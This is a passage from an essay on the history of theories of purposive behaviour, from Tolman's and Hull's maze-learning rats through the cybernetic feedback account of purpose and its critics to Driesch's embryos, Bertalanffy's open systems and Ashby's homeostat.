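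Tolman's later position does not fit either reading of James neatly. Like James, he still treated varied means as evidence, but of a state of the animal that might be wholly physical. This is easier to defend than the claim that one can simply see a purpose, particularly when a rat runs to an empty food box. It also brings back the question of what the state inside the animal is like, which behaviourists had hoped to avoid.

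### Swimming rats and blocked paths

Two experiments at the University of California, where Tolman worked, bear on this question. In *The Role of Kinesthesis in Maze Learning* (1930), Macfarlane tested the theory that a rat learns a maze as a chain of movements, with the feeling of each movement setting off the next. Some rats learned a flooded maze by swimming through it, and Macfarlane then put in a floor so that they had to wade or run. Other rats learned the maze with the floor in place and then had to swim. Running uses a rat's muscles quite differently from swimming, yet the rats still took the correct turns.

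The result rules out a fixed chain of muscle movements. It doesn't rule out a habit of turning left at a particular corner, which a rat could carry out using any way of moving it already knows. Lotze could have made the same defence for his trained spinal cord. Macfarlane's rats also followed the same path throughout, so although they changed how they moved, they didn't have to find a new route.

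Tolman and Honzik's *"Insight" in Rats* (1930) required rats to choose between routes. The maze had three paths to the food. The short path ran straight there. The middle path looped and rejoined the short one, so the two shared a final stretch, which the long path bypassed. The rats learned all three paths and came to prefer the shorter ones. When the experimenters blocked the short path before the point where the middle path rejoined it, the rats turned back and took the middle path.

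For the test, Tolman and Honzik moved the block to the shared stretch. A rat would run down the short path, meet the block and return to the starting point. The middle path was next in its order of preference, but it now led to the same block. Most of the rats skipped it and took the long path.

They had not learned this by failing on the middle path with the block in its new place. They seem to have worked it out from knowing that the two shorter paths share a stretch and that this stretch was closed. But experimenters who later repeated the test got mixed results, so it is unsafe to assume that rats do this reliably. A rat on an open, raised maze may also be able to see which paths lead to the block, in which case it needs good eyesight more than a memory of the layout.

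Tolman went further in 1948, when he proposed that animals learn a "cognitive map" of their surroundings rather than a set of separate responses (Carroll, *Purpose and Cognition*). Many readers have taken this as the point at which he gave up behaviourism, but Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that they are reading later psychology back into the text. Either way, Tolman still needed the demand for food that he had put into his account of purpose, because a rat might know exactly where the food is and not go to it. Critics complained that he hadn't explained how a rat at a choice point gets from thinking to acting.

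### Hull's habit families

Clark Hull, who worked at Yale, wanted to explain the same flexibility by habit alone. He thought that adaptive behaviour is physical through and through. As a spokesman for the opposite view, Hull quoted the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who could conceive of a human machine run by reflexes, but not of a rational and morally responsible man reached in that way. In *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning* (1934), Hull set out a mechanism by which one route could replace another. Applied to a rat that has learned several routes to the same food, it works like this:

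1. Eating involves some small responses, such as licking and salivating, that can occur without food. With practice, they begin to occur earlier and earlier on the way to the food.
2. These small responses produce sensations of their own. The rat therefore has the same internal stimulus at the start of every route that has ended in food.
3. Because the stimulus is present whenever the rat sets off, it becomes connected with the first movement of each route. The routes now form a family, since one stimulus tends to set off any of them.
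4. Food strengthens a habit more when it comes sooner, so the connection with the shortest route is the strongest, and the others rank below it.
5. If something blocks the shortest route, running there no longer leads to food and the habit weakens. When it has become weaker than the next habit in the ranking, the rat takes the next route.

In Hull's account, the rat never compares routes or chooses one in order to reach the food. He added that what happens to one route in the family affects the rest. If a rat finds food in a new place by one route, it becomes more likely to try the others there, without learning each one separately.

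The theory explains ordinary detours well. It accounts for why a rat prefers shorter routes, why it may try a blocked path several times before giving up, and why it then takes the next shortest route. It can also explain the behaviour of Macfarlane's swimmers, if swimming, wading and running have so often brought rats to the same places that the three already belong to one family. That is plausible for running and wading, but less so for swimming, which laboratory rats had hardly ever done before the experiment.

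Hull's theory has more difficulty explaining how rats responded to the blocked stretch in Tolman and Honzik's maze. When the short path fails, the middle path should come next in the ranking, but most of the rats skipped it. A follower of Hull can reply that the failure weakens whatever the rat has connected with the blocked stretch, and so weakens the middle path, which includes that stretch too. But the weakening would have to spread almost at once from a place near the food back to the entrance of a path that the rat has not just tried. Routes that an animal has never used are even harder to explain, since a ranking of old habits doesn't include them unless they resemble something the animal has done before.

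According to New World Encyclopedia's *Edward C. Tolman*, Hull and his followers found alternative explanations of Tolman's results, and the debate became more and more convoluted. One reason may be that the two sides disagreed about less than they thought. Hull's internal stimulus exists before the rat moves, results from food the rat has eaten in the past, and combines with the layout of the maze to determine which path the rat takes. James had given the idea of the end much the same role.

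On the definition reading, Hull's rat has a purpose if it persists and its routes improve, and the habit family is only the mechanism. Hull's account competes with Tolman's only on the evidence reading, where persistence and docility are taken as evidence of something more than habit. To test between the two accounts, an experimenter has to change something other than the route. If the food now makes the rat ill, a rat that runs because it wants the food should stop as soon as it knows where the path leads, while a rat that runs out of habit should set off once more. Later experimenters based their outcome-devaluation tests on this difference.

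## Purpose as negative feedback

While Tolman and Hull argued about what goes on inside a rat, engineers were building machines that corrected their own course and whose inner workings were known. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) used such machines to define purpose in a way that would apply equally to torpedoes, cats and people. Arturo Rosenblueth was a Mexican physiologist at Harvard Medical School, Norbert Wiener a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Julian Bigelow an engineer.

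Their seven-page essay grew out of war work. According to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow had tried to build a device that aimed anti-aircraft guns by forecasting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that reduces the gap between the present state and an intended one. In 1948 he named the new field cybernetics, from the Greek for steersmanship.

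*The Engineering of Purpose* traces negative feedback devices to a water clock that Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria, designed in the third century BC. It kept its water level steady much as a toilet tank does. When the water falls, a float falls with it and opens a valve. The incoming water then lifts the float until the valve shuts.

### From behaviour to purpose

Rosenblueth and colleagues began as behaviourists would, by ignoring what is inside an object. They considered only its input (any outside event that changes the object) and its output (any change the object produces in its surroundings). They defined behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. Since even a falling stone behaves in this sense, they narrowed the term in stages.

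"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from outside. A thrown object's behaviour is passive, and so is a soaring bird's, because the bird steers but the air supplies the energy. The paper divides only active behaviour into purposeful and random, so it can't classify a vulture's gliding towards a carcass as purposeful.

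Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal, for them, was a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event, as when a torpedo meets a ship. They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, but thought voluntary action shows that purposes are real. Someone who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to his mouth, and the right muscles contract without his choosing them. In their view, physiologists who stimulated the motor areas of the brain had failed to reproduce voluntary action because the current set off a movement but not a purpose.

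They used four machines to show what makes a machine purposeful. A roulette wheel is random by design. A clock is orderly and serves its owner's purposes, but it doesn't work towards any final condition. A gun can also serve a purpose, but reaching a target is not part of how it works, since someone can just as well fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, however, is "intrinsically purposeful", as are servomechanisms in general, machines that steer or regulate themselves in this way.

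This definition omits James's contrast between the fixed end and the varying means. A final correlation describes how one run of behaviour ends, whereas James compared several runs with different obstacles. The glass of water comes closer to his idea, because a person can bring it to his mouth by many different movements, but Rosenblueth and colleagues did not include that variation in their definition of a goal. Their wording also fits a torpedo better than a thermostat, which holds a temperature for as long as it is on and never arrives at a final condition.

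### Feedback and varied means

The next division depends on feedback. Engineers use this word for any arrangement in which some of a machine's output returns as input. In positive feedback the returning signal adds to the original one, as when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. Rosenblueth and colleagues used the word more narrowly, for cases in which the remaining distance from a goal controls what the object does next. This is negative feedback, because the signal counteracts the error. They called only purposeful behaviour of this kind "teleological".

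A small calculation shows what such control can do. Suppose an object is at position x on a line and its goal is position g. At each step it measures the error, g − x, and moves by k times that amount:

x(next) = x + k(g − x)

Let the goal be 10 and the starting point 0. With k = 0.5, the object moves to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. The error halves at each step, from 10 to 5, 2.5 and 1.25.

The rule produces alternative movements whenever circumstances change, without containing a list of them. If the object starts at 30, its first move is 10 to the left instead of 5 to the right, and it approaches the goal through 20, 15 and 12.5. If someone knocks it from 7.5 back to −2, its next move is 6 instead of 1.25.

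A machine that stored the successful moves and replayed them (5, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on) would also approach 10 from 0. But from 30 it would approach 40, because it makes the same moves wherever it starts. In James's terms, the replaying machine has a fixed path, while the error-correcting machine has a fixed end and varies its moves to approach it. So although the 1943 paper's definition of a goal leaves out varied means, the mechanism the paper recommends produces them.

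This feedback rule doesn't supply everything James wanted. If a wall stands at 6, the object moves to 5, then to 6, and stays there, pressing against the wall like iron filings against a card. The rule can only reduce the error, so it never moves the object further from its goal to get round an obstacle, the way the frog goes down to escape from the jar. Even without a wall, the end is not perfectly fixed. If a current carries the object back by 1 at every step, it settles at 8, where its correction of 1 cancels the current.

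The rule also doesn't specify where g comes from. In a thermostat it is a setting on the dial, but Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote of signals "from the goal", which could come from a lamp or a ship but not from a final condition that hasn't happened yet. Rózsahegyi (1969), in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, an article on the cybernetic idea of an inner goal, credits the philosopher Israel Scheffler with noticing that the essay's "goal" shifts between the object and the final condition. Calling the lamp the goal doesn't help much, because a machine with its steering reversed would receive the same signals and move away from the light. Rózsahegyi concludes that the goal must be a relation between machine and lamp, and that the machine's internal structure determines which relation. A method that ignores internal structure then has to infer the goal from the machine's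 responses.

Nothing here requires the future to act on the past, since the error at each step already exists when the object responds to it. *The Engineering of Purpose* takes this as the essay's lesson about causes, which now run in a circle. Rosenblueth and colleagues were more evasive, writing that purposefulness as they defined it is "quite independent of causality" and declining to discuss final causes. Nahas thinks they most likely meant that causes belong to the study of a thing's inner workings and purposes to the study of its behaviour. They did say plainly that a teleological system can be deterministic, as the object on the line is.

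### Overshoot and tremor

The size of k matters because each new error is the old one multiplied by 1 − k. The object always starts at 0 here, with its goal at 10:

| Step | k = 0.5 | k = 1.5 | k = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 7.5 | −12.5 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 11.25 | 43.75 |
| 4 | 9.375 | 9.375 | −40.625 |

With k = 1.5, the object overshoots but misses by less each time. With k = 2, it would swing between 0 and 20 forever. With k = 2.5, it overshoots so far that each error is one and a half times as large as the last. A negative k is worse still, because the object moves away from the goal from the start, like a torpedo with its rudder wires crossed. Nothing in the rule would correct this. For much the same reason, Perry had refused to credit a thermostat with a purpose.

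Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that chases a moving light and overshoots. The light then makes it turn back more strongly, it overshoots again, and the swings grow until it misses the light altogether. They saw the same pattern in people with damage to the cerebellum. Such a patient shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but when he tries to carry a glass of water from a table to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, and the water spills.

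As Nahas recounts, this comparison began when Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether there was any illness in which a patient trying to pick up a pencil overshoots and goes into uncontrollable oscillation. Rosenblueth answered at once that there was, and that it was called purpose tremor. In the essay, they later suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

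This can also happen when a patient's corrections are late rather than too strong. Suppose the object on the line has been resting at 0 and responds at each step to the error of one step earlier. In the table, the object settled when k = 1.5. Now it moves to 15, 30, 22.5, −7.5 and −26.25, and the swings keep growing. For the object to be sure to settle, k must now be below 1 instead of below 2. A late correction can push the object in the direction it is already going, so feedback designed to be negative can act as positive feedback at some frequencies of oscillation.

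The tremor is good evidence that reaching for a glass involves feedback, but much weaker evidence that having a purpose consists in feedback. The patient wants the water the whole time, so his purpose survives even though the control that is supposed to constitute it breaks down. A defender can reply that the corrections still depend on where the mouth is. Similarly, an observer who knew that k was 2.5 could work out from the first move, from 0 to 25, that the goal was 10. But on this defence, the purpose lies in how the movements depend on the target, and no longer in the final condition they reach.

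### Amoebas and cats

Feedback behaviour divides further into predictive and non-predictive kinds. An amoeba follows the source it is reacting to but, as far as Rosenblueth and colleagues knew, never anticipates where that source will move. A cat chasing a mouse, by contrast, heads for where the mouse will be.

The rule for the object on the line shows why this helps. Suppose the target retreats by 2 at every step and k = 0.5. The object settles 4 behind the target, because half of that distance is 2, which is only as far as the target moves. If the object aims instead at where the target will be two steps later, the gap shrinks towards zero. Perry had earlier given a similar example of prediction, a migrating bird that leaves before winter arrives.

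They ranked predictions by order. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction, since it predicts only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires a second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target, and shooting with a sling or a bow requires a still higher order. A bloodhound on a trail makes no prediction, since it can judge distance from a scent but not time. They guessed that the nervous systems of rats and dogs can't manage third- or fourth-order prediction, whereas people may be capable of quite high orders. They offered no experimental evidence for this, and it isn't clear from their examples exactly how to count orders.

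Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow acknowledged that each division in their scheme picks out one interesting feature and leaves everything else in an "amorphous remainder". They listed several other ways of dividing behaviour that would have served as well. They preferred theirs partly because it draws attention to prediction, where they hoped to develop increasingly complex tests of what organisms can do.

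### The striking snake

Rosenblueth and colleagues classified a snake's strike at a frog and a frog's strike at a fly as purposeful behaviour without feedback. These movements are so fast that a signal from the eye probably couldn't reach the muscles in time to change them. Yet in the same passage they wrote that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back". They reasoned that reaching a goal requires some signals from the goal at some time.

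Nahas reconciles the two statements by distinguishing a signal that starts an act from signals that guide it as it proceeds. The sight of the frog starts the snake's strike, and nothing guides the strike afterwards. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow probably had this in mind, but it stretches the term they had just defined, because a glance before the act does not let the remaining error control the act while it is under way.

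A striking snake resembles an object that measures the error once and then makes one blind move of that size. If the goal is at 10, the object moves 10 to the right from 0 and 20 to the left from 30, so it reaches the goal from either starting point. But if something pushes it 3 to one side on the way, it lands 3 away from the goal. It shows plasticity but not persistence, which feedback during the movement would provide. This difference justifies putting the snake on a separate branch, and the mistake is the claim that all purposeful behaviour requires feedback.

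Their other example on this branch is harder to defend. Somebody sets a machine to run into a luminous object, although the machine is insensitive to light. It never receives a signal from the goal. The person who set it up may have looked at the object, but a person who aims a gun also looks at the target, and they had already denied that a gun is purposeful.

### The exchange with Taylor

In 1950 *Philosophy of Science*, which had published the essay, carried a three-part exchange about it. Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, began the exchange with *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950). He thought the essay's basic definitions were so loose that they covered almost anything. If behaviour is any change with respect to surroundings, a still object behaves whenever other things move around it. The essay used the word "correlation" only once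 and did not define it, so Taylor took it in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they have some mutual relationship.

On that reading, final correlations are easy to find where nobody would see a purpose. Nahas reports two of Taylor's examples. If a clock happens to break down at midnight on 1 January, its final condition coincides exactly with the start of the year, so the clock counts as purposeful under the 1943 definition. A roulette wheel would also count as purposeful if someone fixed a weight to it so that it tended to stop in one place. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly relying on human purposes. People who say that a torpedo's goal is to hit the ship, rather than to use up its battery, already know what torpedoes are for.

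Strictly requiring feedback would exclude the clock, since the time remaining until midnight doesn't control its mechanism, but it would also exclude the snake. Rosenblueth and colleagues had wanted a class of purposeful behaviour that included movements without feedback, and within that class they could use only the final correlation to distinguish a snake from a broken clock.

James's criterion does better with the clock. If a worn part fails after a certain number of turns, starting the clock an hour later makes it break an hour after midnight. The weighted wheel is a harder case, because it tends to stop in the same place however hard the croupier spins it.

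Rosenblueth and Wiener replied, without Bigelow, in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*. They remarked that there was little if anything in the essay to which Taylor "does not emphatically object". But they changed their position on the wheel. According to Nahas, they revised the classification to allow for passive purposeful behaviour, and gave the weighted roulette and the compass needle as examples. The revision would also have covered the gliding vulture. It also attributed purpose to a magnetised needle, although James had used magnetism to illustrate the absence of purpose.

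Rosenblueth and Wiener's main argument for treating machines and people alike used the example of a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. In either case something registers where the man is and turns the wheels towards him, and does so again if he dodges.

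They insisted that purpose must "be recognizable from the nature of the act" and not from studying the inside of the acting object. Rózsahegyi adds that they considered the designer's purposes irrelevant. In their view, a sound-guided torpedo's goal is the source of the sound, and a mechanical dog that chases a rabbit has the rabbit as its goal. They also allowed for negative goals, as when a machine avoids light.

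The car example is more persuasive about steering than about purpose, because we know from the start that the driver means to run the man down. An observer who saw only the first hundred metres could describe every turn of the wheels and still not know whether the driver meant to kill the man or to return his wallet. The two drivers would behave differently on reaching him, so a behaviourist could wait to see, but would then discover only at the end a purpose the driver had all along.

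In his rejoinder, Taylor thanked the two for clarifying their position. He accepted that he should have explained what he meant by purpose, but denied that the omission weakened his criticisms. He pointed out that Perry had examined virtually the same thesis more than thirty years earlier. He also observed that we have to infer other people's purposes from their behaviour, but don't need to watch our own to discover what we are trying to achieve. He then explained purpose in terms of belief and desire.

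Taylor still saw no way to single out a machine's goal. He cited the philosopher C. A. Mace, who had argued in 1935 that one can plausibly select any state that results from a process as its end. Rosenblueth and Wiener could not easily answer this, because they had ruled out appeals to the designer's intentions and to the machine's internal structure. They could use only the machine's behaviour, and by their definition they had to look for the goal in the state where that behaviour finishes.

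The feedback rule suggests a better answer than the definition does. An observer can move the object to several positions on the line and see where it returns. It returns to 10 from all of them, which distinguishes 10 from other eventual results, such as a flat battery. If someone fits a larger battery, the object does nothing to make it run down at the usual time. The observer has to intervene and compare, as James did with his jar. The test shows that the 1943 definition was defective because it omitted varied means, but it does not exclude the compass needle, which also returns when someone pushes it aside.

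### Does the torpedo have a purpose of its own?

Even if such tests do pick out a ship as the torpedo's target, one can still object that the navy wants the ship sunk and the torpedo wants nothing. On this view, the torpedo has a purpose only because its makers or users have it, and calling the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" mistakes their purpose for its own.

Nahas considers this a fundamental flaw in the cybernetic account. A knife is for cutting because somebody made it or uses it to cut. Purposes of this kind therefore depend on someone whose purposes don't derive from anyone else's, and a theory that takes artefacts as its model can't explain how anyone has such purposes.

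The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave the objection its best-known form in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953). As Nahas reports, Jonas accused the cyberneticians of confusing serving a purpose with carrying one out. In a torpedo, feedback connects a part that senses to a part that steers. Jonas thought that an animal also has needs. It must keep taking in food and renewing its body or it will cease to exist, whereas a machine still exists when switched off. An animal's sensing and moving therefore serve its concern with its own survival, and feedback explains how it pursues food but not why food matters to it.

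Rosenblueth and Wiener don't answer this objection by remarking that the designer's purposes are irrelevant. They are only saying that they meant something else by "purpose". A better reply compares the torpedo with an ordinary gun, as Rózsahegyi does. The gun borrows its purpose from the hunter and the gunsmith as much as the torpedo borrows its purpose from the navy. But the presence of a target makes no difference to how a gun works. If someone who has never seen a gun pulls the trigger by accident, it fires in the same way whether the bullet hits an animal or nothing. Once a target comes within range of a homing torpedo, everything the torpedo does depends on the target. Both machines have borrowed purposes, so borrowing can't explain this difference.

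The torpedo's target can also differ from what its makers want. A sound-guided torpedo might lose the enemy ship, pick up the propeller noise of the submarine that fired it, and turn back towards the submarine. It would then serve nobody's purpose, but the crew would still do well to regard it as homing on them and to expect it to correct its course if they changed theirs. It steers towards noise because its makers built it that way, but an observer can establish that it does so, and predict where it will go, without knowing that it had makers.

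Rózsahegyi thinks this is not enough, because only the builders' aims can explain why the machine seeks sound instead of avoiding it and which final relation it is built to bring about. That is true of torpedoes, but a purpose that comes from outside can still be a thing's own. Shepherds bred the urge to herd into sheepdogs, but a sheepdog that rounds up children in a garden is pursuing its own end, whatever the shepherds intended.

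Jonas could accept all of this and point out that the sheepdog gets hungry. The reply shows that a torpedo's behaviour has a direction independent of anyone's intentions at the time, but not that anything is at stake for the torpedo, which destroys itself by succeeding. An act can be purposeful without helping the one who performs it to survive, since a honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies too. But unlike the torpedo, which has never needed anything, the bee has fed and kept itself alive until then.

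How much this matters depends on how one reads James. If his criterion is evidence of purpose, the torpedo is a false positive. If it defines purpose, Jonas has described a further difference between animals and machines that the word "purpose" was never meant to cover.

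## Equifinality and self-adjusting systems

Jonas had objected that a torpedo never has to maintain itself as an animal does. By then biologists had spent half a century arguing about how animals maintain themselves. Their most puzzling case was the young embryo, which has no muscles or nerves to steer with but can still reach its normal form after an experimenter removes half of it. It seems to have a fixed end and varying means, although hardly anyone would say it has an idea of that end.

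### Driesch's sea urchins

In 1888 the German anatomist Wilhelm Roux killed one of the first two cells of a frog's egg with a hot needle. The surviving cell grew into half an embryo, like a complete one cut down the middle. Roux thought that an egg contains a complicated structure, which its cells divide among themselves as they multiply. On his theory, each of the first two cells can form only half an animal.

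Three years later the German zoologist Hans Driesch tried a similar experiment on sea urchins, which *From Machine-Theory to Entelechy* counts among his first and best known. He shook the embryos hard at the two-cell stage, which killed one cell in some of them and separated the two cells in others. At first an isolated cell developed as Roux would have predicted, dividing into a group of cells that matched half of a normal embryo. By the first evening about 200 cells formed an open hemisphere, but its rim had begun to bend inwards, and the next morning it was a complete, swimming hollow ball. Driesch still expected it to form half a gut, but it became a whole larva, normal except that it was small.

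He went on to show that one of the first four cells can produce a whole larva, and so can three of the four together. When he squeezed embryos between glass plates, the first eight cells lay in a flat sheet instead of two rings of four. This put their nuclei in abnormal positions relative to each other, but the larvae were still normal. Conversely, two whole eggs fused into one can develop into a single normal sea urchin.

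This ability has limits. When Driesch cut a somewhat older embryo so that one part had none of the future gut, that part formed only outer organs. Separated comb jelly cells develop into half-larvae. In 1895 the American zoologist T. H. Morgan found that even in Roux's frogs, the surviving cell could make a whole embryo if he turned the egg over, though it made only half an embryo if he left the egg alone.

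Driesch believed that his results ruled out any mechanical explanation:

1. Suppose that a machine inside the embryo builds the larva, where a machine is any definite arrangement of physical and chemical parts.
2. A piece of the embryo also builds a whole larva, wherever the experimenter cuts it from and, above a certain minimum, whatever its size. So every such piece must contain a complete machine.
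3. The possible pieces overlap. The same cell would therefore have to be a different part of the machine in each of them.
4. No machine stays intact when someone removes or rearranges its parts at will.
5. So no machine builds the larva.

Driesch had already argued against outside influences and the chemical breakdown of a complicated substance as explanations, so he concluded that a factor unknown to physics was responsible. He called it entelechy, after Aristotle's word for something that has its end in itself. Leitão (2021) describes entelechy in *Jacob von Uexküll* as an agent outside matter that organizes matter. Driesch's belief in such a factor made him a vitalist, someone who believes that physics and chemistry can't explain life.

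His argument works against a machine in which each part has one fixed job. But suppose a substance enters at one end of a row of cells and leaves at the other, so that its concentration falls evenly from 9 to 0. Every cell follows the same rule and becomes gut if the concentration around it is above 6. In a row of 12 cells, the first four become gut. If someone removes half the row and the same concentrations return at the two ends, the first two of the remaining six become gut. Each cell's job depends on where it is, so no cell contains a particular part of the plan.

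Driesch had considered influences that spread inwards from the ends, and objected that they would build parts of the normal size there however short the piece was. That is true of an influence that fades over a fixed distance, but the one in this example stretches or shrinks with the row. The example doesn't show how sea urchins develop. It also needs some way of telling one end from the other, but Driesch himself supposed that every small part of the egg has a direction, like a magnet. He had missed at least one alternative, and his conclusion depended on having excluded them all.

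### Russell's five marks

E. S. Russell, a Scottish marine biologist, thought that neither mechanism nor conscious purpose explains what organisms do. In 1945 he listed the marks of what he called directive activity, whether in behaviour, in the working of the body or in growth. An abridged version of his chapter appears as *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (Russell, 2018). The marks are:

1. Action stops when it reaches the goal.
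2. If it does not reach the goal, it usually persists.
3. It may vary, either by switching to another method or by using one method more to make up for the failure of another.
4. It can reach the same goal from different beginnings and in different ways.
5. Conditions limit it but do not determine it.

The first mark is more informative when someone else achieves the goal for the animal. A beetle on its back stops struggling if you give it something to cling to. A rabbit that has lost blood makes new red cells, and one that has received extra blood destroys the surplus. But if an experimenter bleeds a rabbit and quickly replaces the blood, the rabbit does neither, so its body is responding to the amount of blood it has, not to the bleeding or the transfusion.

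Russell took one example of the third mark from the surgeon Alexis Carrel. A wound closes partly because the tissue beneath it contracts and partly because skin cells spread over it. According to Carrel, if one process is prevented, the other speeds up and the wound heals on the same schedule. The best example of the fourth mark is the newt's eye. An adult newt that loses its lens grows a new one from the upper edge of the iris, a tissue that does not form the lens in the embryo. Driesch's embryos also reached the usual form from unusual material, but the difference was in the amount of material rather than the type of tissue.

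The trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond animal *Stentor* shows several of the marks together. The American zoologist H. S. Jennings directed a stream of coloured particles at one. It first bent away. When this failed, it briefly reversed the beating of its hairs, which drove the water off, and when that failed too, it contracted into its tube. After half a minute it stretched out again, met the particles, and contracted at once without repeating the earlier responses. Eventually it broke loose and swam away. Pflüger's frogs also changed their movements after a failure, but they had a spinal cord, whereas *Stentor* has no nervous system.

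Russell conceded that the first and fourth of these marks are not peculiar to life. A stone rolls downhill until it reaches the bottom, and an unstable system may settle into the same equilibrium from different starting points. He relied instead on active persistence and the use of alternative means, which he attributed to an element of striving, usually unconscious.

The fifth mark is less convincing. Russell pointed out that melon seedlings grew faster after experimenters cut away part of their food store. This shows that the food supply alone does not determine growth. But the conditions also include the state of the seedling, and nothing in the experiment suggests that all the conditions together fail to determine growth.

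### Bertalanffy's open systems

The Austrian biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy accepted Driesch's facts but thought they had a physical explanation. He used the word equifinality for reaching the same final state from different initial states and in different ways. Von Bertalanffy (1968) explains in *General System Theory* that physics had mostly studied closed systems, which are isolated from their surroundings. A living thing is an open system, because it continually takes in material, breaks it down and gets rid of the remains. It can therefore settle into a steady state, in which the amounts of material in it stay constant while material passes through.

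His simplest example is a substance that enters at a constant rate and disappears at a rate proportional to the amount present. If x is the amount, 6 units enter per hour, and 2x units disappear per hour, then:

dx/dt = 6 − 2x

The amount stops changing when 2x equals 6, so the steady state is 3. Below 3, more enters than leaves, and above 3, more leaves than enters. Starting with none of the substance or with 10 units gives:

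| Hours | Start at 0 | Start at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.90 | 5.58 |
| 1 | 2.59 | 3.95 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 3.13 |
| 3 | 2.99 | 3.02 |

For comparison, take a closed vessel in which substance A turns into B at rate 2A and B turns back into A at rate B. The reaction balances when B = 2A, so B ends up as two thirds of the total. A vessel that starts with 30 units of A finishes with 20 of B, and one that starts with 60 finishes with 40. The final amount of B depends on how much the vessel held at the start, because nothing can enter or leave.

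Von Bertalanffy's theorem states only that a closed system cannot be equifinal in *all* its quantities, though it can be in some. The vessel finishes with 20 units of B whether it starts with 30 units of A or 30 of B, and the final amount of B is twice that of A whatever the total. Driesch's result was similar in one respect, because half the material gave a larva of normal proportions but reduced size. The final state of an open system can also depend on how it started. A gas ring with a steady supply can stay lit or unlit, depending on whether someone has struck a match.

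Von Bertalanffy also explained why such processes look as if the future controls them. His formula for an animal's growth gives its present length in terms of a final length it has not yet reached. But that final length is the ratio of two present quantities, the rate of building up and the coefficient of breaking down. He wrote that the final state is therefore not a *vis a fronte*, the pull from in front that James had also rejected. In one set of rats, a vitamin deficiency stopped growth on the fiftieth day, but after returning to a normal diet they caught up to the usual adult weight.

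An open system can partly offset a disturbance. In a more elaborate model, material enters faster when there is less of it inside. Suppose the amount inside is x, and material enters at a rate of 10 − x and disappears at a rate of x. The amount then settles at 5. If the rate of disappearance triples to 3x, the amount falls to 2.5, but intake rises from 5 to 7.5. Without that rise, the amount would fall further. Von Bertalanffy called this adaptation, although the system settles at a new level instead of returning to the old one.

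This shows, against Driesch, that a system can reach the same end from different beginnings without violating physics. It does not explain how half an embryo makes a gut in the right place, because a single concentration has no shape. Von Bertalanffy acknowledged this, calling his account an "explanation in principle" and writing that nobody could yet give the detailed steps from egg to animal.

### The leaking tank

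The equation dx/dt = 6 − 2x also describes a tank of water. A tap adds water at a constant rate, and a narrow pipe at the bottom lets it out at a rate proportional to the depth. The depth approaches 3 whether the tank starts empty or nearly overflowing, and it returns to 3 if someone pours in another bucketful. The tank therefore has both plasticity and persistence, although nobody supposes that it is trying to reach that depth.

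Principia Cybernetica Web's short dictionary entry *Equifinality* says that von Bertalanffy used equifinality to distinguish organisms from physical devices, and that computer models have blurred the distinction. The tank blurred that distinction before computer models did.

Replying that the tank is too simple doesn't help much, since the criterion didn't measure complexity. A better reply uses Russell's demand for alternative means. If someone half blocks the outlet, so that the water leaves at a rate of x instead of 2x, the level rises to 6 and stays there. The tank doesn't open another outlet or turn down the tap. Water leaves faster when it is deeper only because deeper water presses harder. A stricter definition might require that a response could have varied independently of the condition that triggers it.

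Von Bertalanffy had less need of a reply, because he did not treat equifinality as purpose. He first set aside fitness, the mere usefulness of an arrangement such as thorns or a fur coat. Among processes directed towards an end, he then distinguished several types:

- Some processes simply approach a final state, so that one can describe them as if they depended on it.
- Some depend on a structure built to bring about a result. These include machines and the feedback that keeps a mammal's temperature steady.
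- Equifinal processes reach the same end without any such fixed structure, through the interaction of their parts.
- True purposiveness requires foresight. The goal is already present in thought and directs the action.

Von Bertalanffy thought that true purposiveness was characteristic of human behaviour and connected with language. He thought the vitalists were wrong to explain the middle two types by the last, because an embryo would then need superhuman intelligence. The tank is an objection only if equifinality counts as purpose. Von Bertalanffy came close to counting it as purpose in another chapter, where he listed equifinality among the models of "teleological or directed behavior".

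His classification also connects equifinality with feedback. He thought that development begins with free interaction and gradually adds fixed arrangements, which work more efficiently but leave the organism less able to recover from damage. This would fit Driesch's finding that an early embryo can rebuild itself from almost any part, while a later one can't. His view also suggests a disadvantage of feedback, since a thermostat can hold a temperature well only while its wiring is correct.

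### Ashby's homeostat

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine that could change its own wiring. In *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952), he asked how a nervous system could be entirely mechanical and still improve its behaviour. His standard example was a kitten that at first may almost walk into a fire or spit at it, but later sits at a comfortable distance.

Ashby began with essential variables, the quantities that an animal must keep within limits to survive, such as its temperature. While these variables stay within their limits, the animal's internal connections can stay the same. If one strays too far, some of the connections change. If the change doesn't help, another follows, until a set of connections brings the variable back within its limits, which stops the changes. Ashby called such a system ultrastable.

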